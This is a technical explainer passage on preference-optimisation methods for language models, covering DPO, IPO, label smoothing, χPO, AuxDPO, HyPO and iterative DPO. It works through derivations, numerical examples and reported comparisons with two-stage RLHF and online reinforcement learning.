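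Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, explain why the KL penalty stops working when people unanimously prefer response A to response B. The optimal policy depends on the odds of that human preference raised to the power of 1/β. When the preference is unanimous, the odds are infinite and remain so when raised to any positive power. The optimal policy therefore never produces B, whether β is 0.01 or 100.

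This argument applies exactly only if the policy can adjust each pair independently. In a real network, similar pairs with conflicting labels can keep the margins finite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also suggest that two-stage RLHF is less affected in practice because reward models don't fit the labels perfectly. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats this explanation.

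### Deriving IPO

Bradley-Terry rewards are on the scale of log-odds, where raising a preference rate from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 and raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues instead use the preference rate itself as the reward. Let w(y) be the probability that people prefer response y to a random response from the source of the dataset. The objective is

E[w(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

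This has the same form as the RLHF objective, so the best policy is proportional to π_ref × exp(w/β). For responses A and B, taking logarithms and subtracting gives

margin = (w(A) − w(B))/β

Because w lies between 0 and 1, the best margin can't exceed 1/β. One could train a policy by minimising the squared difference between the two sides of this equation, but nobody knows w. The researchers replace w(A) − w(B) with a single label, I, which is 1 if A won and 0 if B won:

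average of (margin − I/β)²

The replacement works when A and B are drawn independently from the same source, even though the average label for a pair usually differs from w(A) − w(B). The margin is a(A) − a(B), where a(y) is the log-ratio of y, and w averages 1/2 over that source. Multiplying the margin by either I or w(A) − w(B) and averaging over all pairs therefore gives the same result, the average of (2w(y) − 1) × a(y), so the two squared losses differ only by a constant.

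Each labelled pair can be read in both orders. Reading the chosen response first gives (margin − 1/β)², and reading it second gives margin². The average of these two terms is

(margin − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²)

The last term is constant, and dropping it leaves the loss for identity preference optimisation, or IPO:

loss = (margin − 1/(2β))²

With a beta of 0.1, the target margin is 5. The policy in the opening example, with a margin of 17, has an IPO loss of 144, up from 25 at the start of training. (Some papers write the loss as (β × margin − 1)², which doubles the target for the same beta.)

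In toy experiments with three possible responses, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained DPO and IPO on one label per pair, with one response beating both others. DPO learned to always produce that response at every beta they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference policy as beta increased. These experiments didn't use a language model, so they confirm the algebra but provide little evidence about text quality.

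### What a finite target leaves unsolved

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO controls the ratio of two responses' probabilities, but not how far each probability moves. For example, if the chosen response's log-probability falls by 5 and the rejected response's falls by 10, the margin is 5, and with a beta of 0.1 the loss is zero. Razin and colleagues also found displacement with IPO in their one-token experiment.

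A pair can also reach IPO's target while the policy still ranks it wrongly. Chen and colleagues show that the ideal policy gap under IPO is the reference gap plus 1/(2β). If the reference gap is −12 and β is 0.1, the ideal policy gap is −7. β would have to be below about 0.042 for the policy to favour the chosen response.

### Label smoothing and early stopping

Label smoothing keeps the sigmoid but assumes that a proportion ε of labels are wrong:

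loss = −(1 − ε) ln sigmoid(β × margin) − ε ln sigmoid(−β × margin)

Setting the slope to zero gives a target margin of ln((1 − ε)/ε)/β. The table compares the targets when beta is 0.1.

| Method | All labels favour the chosen response | 80% of labels favour it |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | no limit | 13.9 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 22.0 | 10.5 |
| IPO | 5.0 | 3.0 |

IPO's target for a unanimous pair makes beta times the margin equal to 0.5. Label smoothing gives the same target when ε is 0.38, so IPO in effect treats a single label as if only 62% of people would agree with it. This seems too cautious when the responses differ by a factual error, and perhaps about right when they differ doubtfully in style. Label smoothing lets developers choose ε to match how often labellers disagree. The slope of its loss with respect to the margin is also bounded, whereas IPO's grows in proportion to the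 distance from the target, so a wrong label on a pair with a large margin has a much larger effect on training under IPO.

Early stopping limits the margins without changing the best-fitting policy. The result depends on the learning rate and on how quickly the network fits each pair, so easy pairs may reach large margins before difficult ones have moved much. It also needs a stopping criterion other than the training loss, which usually keeps falling. Like IPO and label smoothing, early stopping doesn't control which responses gain probability, although it leaves less time for displacement.

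### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Gao and colleagues measured how the policy in two-stage RLHF can exploit errors in the reward model. DPO has no separate reward model, but its policies also deteriorate when they move too far from the reference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested DPO, IPO and SLiC on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using seven values of beta for each method and Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries with those in the dataset for 256 held-out posts.

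As KL divergence increased, win rates rose and then fell for all three methods. Many of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs with small betas performed best after a quarter of an epoch, and then their win rates declined while their KL divergence kept growing. These policies got worse before they had seen most of the pairs, so repeating data can't be the cause.

The smallest model reached higher KL divergences at the same betas and began to deteriorate almost immediately. IPO generally stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO or SLiC, and the largest IPO model showed little or no over-optimisation. This result supports using a finite target, although a win rate measured on 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

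For DPO and SLiC, the training loss and the accuracy of the implicit rewards had little relation to win rate, so they were of little use for detecting over-optimisation. IPO's accuracy appeared weakly related to win rate, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Adding a length penalty to DPO did not stop the 2.8-billion-parameter model from over-optimising, and at low KL divergences the model did worse than with ordinary DPO.

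The paper attributes the decline to the many different policies that fit the same data equally well. Suppose A, B and C are the only possible responses, the reference policy produces them equally often, and the dataset contains two labels, one for A over B and one for B over A. The DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B have equal probabilities. A policy that produces A and B 50% of the time each therefore has the same loss as one that produces each 1% of the time and the unseen response C 98% of the time. Real datasets also leave nearly all possible responses unseen.

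A small simulation with a network showed the same thing. The researchers trained the network to choose paths through a branching tree, first on three demonstrations and then on a single comparison between two paths. Training with each of the three losses moved substantial probability to paths outside the comparison at betas of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. The amount varied considerably between repeated DPO runs, as expected if many solutions fit equally well.

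### A stronger penalty

Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent over-optimisation when training uses a fixed dataset. The KL divergence depends on the logarithm of π/π_ref, so it grows slowly even when a policy makes a rare response thousands of times more likely. The chi-squared divergence instead depends on the square:

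χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ × average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference policy's responses

Suppose the reference policy writes a certain response once in every 10,000 samples. The estimated reward is 1 for that response and 0 for every other, and beta is 0.1. The policy that maximises the KL-penalised reward writes the rare response 69% of the time. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is 5.7, so the penalty is only 0.57 points of reward. Its chi-squared divergence is about 2,400, so a chi-squared penalty with the same beta would be about 240 points.

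Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, keeps the KL penalty and adds the chi-squared one. Solving for the reward as in DPO gives

r = β × (π/π_ref + ln(π/π_ref)) + a constant for the prompt

The constant cancels as before, so the only change to DPO's loss is to add π/π_ref to each log-ratio. In the example, the best policy now gives the rare response a probability of only 0.09%. That is far too low if the estimated reward is correct, but it avoids a serious failure if the estimate comes from a couple of mistaken labels. A dataset that hardly ever includes such a response can't be used to tell which is true, and χPO is deliberately designed for the worse case, in which the estimate is wrong.

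χPO is guaranteed to compete with a given good policy if it has enough data, and the amount it needs depends on how well the reference policy's responses cover that policy. Researchers call this single-policy concentrability. A weaker guarantee would require the data to cover every policy that training might produce, including bad ones that look good by chance. One measure of coverage is the average of π/π_ref over the good policy's own responses. It is 1 for the reference policy itself, 2 for a policy that keeps half of the reference policy's responses, and 10,000 for one that always produces the rare response above. χPO can therefore compete with the policy that keeps half of the responses using a moderate amount of data, but the guarantee offers little assurance about the one that always produces the rare response. The theory also assumes that the compared responses come from the reference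 policy and that the network can represent a suitable policy.

The chi-squared term does very little to stop likelihoods from falling. When a response becomes less likely than under the reference policy, π/π_ref is between 0 and 1, so adding it to the log-ratio changes little. In the opening example, the chosen response's term changes from −5 to −4.99, and the loss is still 0.168. By Pipano and colleagues' test, the combined penalty has its minimum at t = 0.57, which is closer to 1 than the KL penalty's 0.37 but still too low for the penalty to resist displacement.

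Pipano and colleagues tested SquaredPO for over-optimisation by training Llama 3 8B Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs. They report that SquaredPO was more robust than DPO, reduced displacement and performed competitively on general benchmarks. The result is promising, but it comes from one model and one training dataset, and the benefit was mainly stability rather than better responses.

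## When DPO and two-stage RLHF produce different policies

Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO as a way to avoid reinforcement learning without "loss of generality". They left open how its policies would generalise compared with learning from an explicit reward model. Two-stage RLHF and DPO should both reach the best policy for people's true rewards if four conditions hold:

- People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.
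- The policy can be any distribution over responses, and the reward model any scoring function.
- The comparisons cover every possible response.
- Training continues until each loss reaches its minimum.

Breaking the first condition doesn't by itself separate the methods. If people's preferences are cyclic, for example, the reward model and DPO minimise the same loss and arrive at the same wrong scores. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that the two methods have the same optima whenever reward models and policies can express the same set of rewards, however few comparisons there are. Poor coverage leaves many such optima, though, and the two methods may settle on different ones. (Yang and colleagues' condition on the reference gap isn't in the list because the methods share an optimum even when it fails.)

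### A policy with too few parameters

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) drops the assumption that the policy can be any distribution. DPO then finds the closest match to people's preferences among the rewards that the policy can express. The result depends on how often people compared each pair, as it does when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong.

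In one example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so it produces each response a third of the time. Raising θ makes the first response more likely and the second less likely, and no value of θ makes both more likely than the third.

With a beta of 1, the implicit rewards of the first and third responses differ by θ, and their true rewards differ by 1. If nearly all the comparisons are between these two responses, DPO sets θ close to 1 to fit them. But this makes the second response, which is the best, much less likely. The table shows the result with a beta of 1 and unlimited Bradley-Terry data. In the "lopsided" row, 98% of comparisons are between the first and third responses, and each of the other two pairs makes up 1%.

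| Policy | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Reward 1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.00 |
| DPO, equal comparisons | 20.5% | 48.1% | 31.4% | 2.17 |
| DPO, lopsided comparisons | 63.9% | 10.4% | 25.7% | 1.85 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | 9.1% | 66.4% | 24.5% | 2.42 |

DPO can lower the probability of the best response even when the comparisons are less lopsided than this. If the other two pairs are equally common, it does so once the first and third responses are compared about 3.7 times as often as either of those pairs. More data in the same proportions or a better optimiser wouldn't help, because this policy minimises the DPO loss.

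The comparison favors RLHF because it assumes the reward model has learned all three rewards correctly. A reward model limited to the same one-parameter family would learn the same distorted rewards as DPO, and reinforcement learning would then produce DPO's policy. The example therefore shows the advantage of a reward model that is more flexible than the policy. Developers usually build both from the same kind of network, so it's unclear how large this advantage is for models with billions of parameters.

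### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a method called AuxDPO, which gives each response in the training data an adjustable number of its own, δ:

loss = −ln sigmoid(β × margin + δ(chosen) − δ(rejected)) + λ × |average of δ × gradient of ln π_ref|²

The δ values can account for the parts of the reward that the policy can't represent. Without the second term, they could fit every label by themselves, and the policy would learn nothing. The second term pushes the δ values towards combinations that would leave RLHF's best policy unchanged, at least if that policy stays near the reference policy.

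In the example, the gradients of the three log-probabilities at θ = 0 are 1, −1 and 0, so AuxDPO must give the first two responses the same δ. Relative to the third response, the true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. Subtracting a δ of 1.5 from each of the first two rewards leaves −0.5 and 0.5, which the policy can express with θ = −0.5. The best response then has a probability of 50.6% and the average reward is 2.20, however uneven the comparisons are. That average is still below RLHF's 2.42 because AuxDPO relies on an approximation that is accurate only when beta is large.

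The method was tested on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly after training on either UltraFeedback or part of the benchmark.

| Training data | Before training | DPO | IPO | DPO-Positive | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |
| 80% of MMLU-Pro | 25.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

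On history questions, DPO with UltraFeedback lowered accuracy from 38.1% to 32.6%, while AuxDPO raised it to 47.4%.

AuxDPO also clearly did better in runs that trained only the last layer or a few small added matrices, as the theory predicts. But it also did better in runs that trained all the parameters, where an inflexible policy is less obviously a problem. Part of the benefit may come from regularisation, because when each pair has only one label, the δ values can account for part of that label and reduce the pressure for ever larger margins. The experiments didn't include two-stage RLHF, so they don't show that AuxDPO's policies are closer to RLHF's.

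### A reward model that is too simple

In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) analyse the case where rewards are weighted sums of features, and so are the policies' log-probabilities, up to a constant for each prompt. With n comparisons, the error from limited data is roughly √(number of reward features/n) for RLHF. For DPO, it is roughly √(number of policy features/n), provided beta shrinks at the same rate. If the policy needs 100 times as many features as the reward model, DPO needs about 100 times as many comparisons for the same error. A limited reward model can instead put RLHF at a disadvantage.

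If the true reward isn't a weighted sum of the reward model's features, RLHF has an additional error that more data can't remove. DPO's corresponding error is beta times the KL divergence between the best available policy and the ideal one, and Nika and colleagues argue that developers can control it by lowering beta as the dataset grows. However, this error is also how far the best available policy falls short of the ideal policy on the KL-penalised objective, so it approaches zero only if the available policies include nearly ideal ones.

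The two analyses favour different methods because they limit different components. Gopalan and colleagues restrict the policy but give RLHF the correct reward, while Nika and colleagues also consider a reward model that can't represent the correct reward.

### Responses missing from the data

In the earlier example with rewards of 1 and 0 and a beta of 1, the best policy produces the two responses 73.1% and 26.9% of the time. Lowering both log-probabilities by 0.1 leaves the margin and the DPO loss unchanged but frees 9.5% of the probability for other responses. If all of it goes to a third response that has probability 10⁻²⁰ under the reference policy, the KL divergence rises from 0.11 to about 4.2.

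Two-stage RLHF would almost never produce the third response. Even if the reward model mistakenly gave it a reward of 10, its probability under the best policy would be about 10⁻¹⁶.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives a proof based on a similar three-response example. It measures coverage by the largest value of π/π_ref, assuming the compared responses come from the reference policy. DPO's guarantee requires a limit on this ratio for every policy that training could produce, while the guarantee for online reinforcement learning requires a limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

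RLHF can work with less data coverage than DPO because its KL penalty applies to whatever the policy generates, and because developers commonly clip or normalise rewards, whereas DPO's log-ratios are unbounded. If every reward lies between −R and R, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R/β.

This bound can be loose. With R = 5 and a beta of 0.1, it allows a KL divergence of 100. Song and colleagues point out that even a policy with a modest KL divergence can make some responses exponentially more likely than the reference policy does. Their guarantee for RLHF is never worse than their guarantee for DPO, but it may not be much better.

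Even with good coverage, DPO can make the policy worse if the policy is too inflexible. This can happen in Gopalan and colleagues' example, where π/π_ref can never exceed 3. Song and colleagues' guarantee for DPO doesn't apply there because it assumes that the implicit reward is accurate on typical responses from the reference policy, which the example's one-parameter policy can't satisfy.

### A penalty on fresh responses

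Song and colleagues propose a compromise called HyPO (hybrid preference optimization). It keeps the DPO loss for the labelled pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on new responses from the current policy. These responses don't need labels, so HyPO needs no reward model, but unlike DPO, it has to generate text during training.

The table shows results for summaries of Reddit posts, averaged over three random seeds, with GPT-4 as the judge.

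| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

KL divergence clearly falls for both models. The gain in win rate is less certain for the smaller model, since each win rate has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. The researchers acknowledge that PPO's published win rates in a similar setup are still higher.

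Training the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback with DPO raised the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 26.0% to 28.4%, while training them with HyPO raised it to 30.7%. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of 10, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it practically unchanged at 8.09.

### Labelling fresh responses

Developers can also label the policy's new responses and run DPO again, which is called iterative DPO. Each round then compares responses from the latest policy. If one round shifts probability to poor responses, they can appear as rejected responses in the next round.

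The benefit of further training rounds depends on who or what labels the new responses. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma 2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, which raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 5.9% to 10.1%. They then ran two more rounds on new prompts. When an explicit reward model labelled the new responses, the win rate rose to 13.9%. When the DPO model's own implicit reward labelled them, it rose only to 11.1%, a gain small enough to be noise. Both reward models had learned from the same original comparisons.

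### Ranking unfamiliar responses

The implicit reward's accuracy matters even if nobody uses it for labelling, because it measures how training has changed the policy. If a good new response gets a lower implicit reward than a bad one, training has shifted the odds towards the bad one.

Lin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models on three preference datasets, using Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments, about the 50% expected if the two were equally good. On pairs from other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%. They report that the implicit reward lost 3% in accuracy on average under such shifts, and 7% at most. The explicit model also did better in separate tests where only the prompts or only the responses were unfamiliar.

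*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) traces the difference to individual tokens. An explicit reward model computes its score from its internal representation of the response, which tends to be similar for responses with similar meanings, so training that raises the reward of "Yes" usually raises the reward of "Sure" too. In a policy, however, "Yes" and "Sure" compete for probability at the same position, so making one more likely can make the other less likely.

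One experiment compared explicit reward models, as used in two-stage RLHF, with the implicit ones that DPO trains. The prompts asked whether a language model agreed with a statement. The chosen responses expressed agreement and the rejected ones disagreement. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases of those responses, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit ones were only about 2% accurate. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the implicit models preferred the paraphrase of the rejected response in almost every pair.

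The difference was smaller with real preference data. After training on UltraFeedback, explicit reward models generally did better on the dataset's test responses, on paraphrases and on translations into French and Spanish. Implicit rewards did as well or better on mathematics and code. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, found that explicit models had an advantage when moving from Reddit posts to news articles, so it isn't settled which kind of reward generalizes better to a new subject.

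### Why the extra stage can help

A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons used to train it, and sampling from the policy adds none. Swamy and colleagues therefore ask why two-stage training so often outperforms DPO.

One explanation for the difference is that good responses are often easier to recognise than to write. For example, a short rule may be enough to score summaries, but a policy that writes good summaries has to make many difficult choices. DPO searches all the policies that fit the comparisons. Two-stage RLHF first finds a simple reward that fits them, then searches only the policies that are optimal for such a reward. This narrower search could need less data even if the reward model and the policy are equally large networks.

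"All Roads Lead to Likelihood" tested rival explanations for the advantage of online over offline training, using Pythia models on Reddit summaries. Both versions used DPO as the optimiser, so differences between PPO and DPO could not affect the comparison. The paper found evidence against attributing the whole advantage to better regularisation, easier optimisation with on-policy samples, or the wider range of data available to a reward model. It doesn't claim to have ruled these factors out, only to have found the least evidence against its own explanation.

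A model can learn to recognise good responses through DPO's implicit reward without learning to write them, which is evidence against the idea that implicit rewards rank responses poorly because DPO has to learn both. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with the implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model, but it generated no correct routes.

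The DPO loss allows a trained policy to still rarely produce correct responses, because it requires only a change in relative probability. With a beta of 0.1, an implicit reward gap of 1 can mean that correct responses become at most about 22,000 times as likely. If the reference policy produces a correct response once in 10¹² attempts, the trained policy might still produce one only once in 45 million attempts.

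This result shows that a model doesn't always have to learn to generate good responses to recognise them. It also shows that an explicit reward model isn't always better at recognising good responses, even on a task where generating them is much harder. It doesn't refute Swamy and colleagues' explanation, which is about how much data it takes to find a good policy.

### Stopping before the optimum

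Real training also breaks the fourth condition. In Nika and colleagues' bounds, each training step multiplies the remaining error by about 1 − 1/n for the reward model and 1 − β/n for DPO. With β = 0.1, DPO would need roughly ten times as many steps as the reward model for the same proportional reduction. These are upper bounds for simple models trained by gradient descent, but they fit the earlier finding that a smaller β makes DPO's steps smaller.

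Two-stage RLHF may stop short as well, as PPO did in the 2023 film-review experiment.

### DPO against reinforcement learning

The 2023 experiments favoured DPO, but later comparisons mostly favour online training. Song and colleagues summarise three from 2024. In a separate paper from the one on generalised losses, Tang and colleagues repeatedly found that online methods did better and concluded that on-policy sampling was essential. Tajwar and colleagues found that on-policy sampling and contrastive losses like DPO's each helped, and recommended combining them. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, by Shusheng Xu and colleagues, found that PPO outperformed DPO and argued that PPO excludes some undesirable policies that DPO allows.

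The size of the gap varies widely. In Ackermann and colleagues' summarisation experiments, GRPO beat DPO with all four models, by 0.5 to 16.3 percentage points.

Much of this evidence compares DPO on a fixed dataset with reinforcement learning on fresh responses, so the difference in results may come partly from the data. Iterative DPO also uses fresh responses, and Lin and colleagues' results suggest that it can recover some of the benefit if a good reward model labels them. On present evidence, well-tuned online reinforcement learning is usually better than DPO on a fixed dataset, but DPO takes much less compute and is sometimes nearly as good.

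### DPO in recent training pipelines

Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, describes how four model families released in 2025 used DPO:

| Model | Released | Use of DPO |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 3 | July | after SFT, on responses that include the model's reasoning |
| Olmo 3 | November | after SFT, on responses that include the model's reasoning |
| LFM2 (Liquid AI) | November | a length-normalised version, before a final stage of reinforcement learning with checkable answers |
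| Nemotron 3 (NVIDIA) | December | combined with a related loss in one offline stage, on data scored by a generative reward model |

He thinks DPO works especially well when a model has learned from many different teacher models, as Olmo 3 did, and may help less in cleaner recipes. He says DPO can produce a good model but not the best one, because a fixed dataset limits how much it can improve the model. He suggests that most large labs have enough engineers to run methods with higher peak performance. This is one developer's interpretation, not a controlled comparison of the four pipelines.

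Developers also differ over which models' responses to use. Lambert says that including some responses from the model being trained helped in Tülu 3, an earlier model from his group. Olmo 3's strong-versus-weak pairs instead came from two Qwen3 models, based on the Delta Learning hypothesis that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than which models wrote the responses. In 2026, the LLM-jp-4 project used only responses from its own SFT model.
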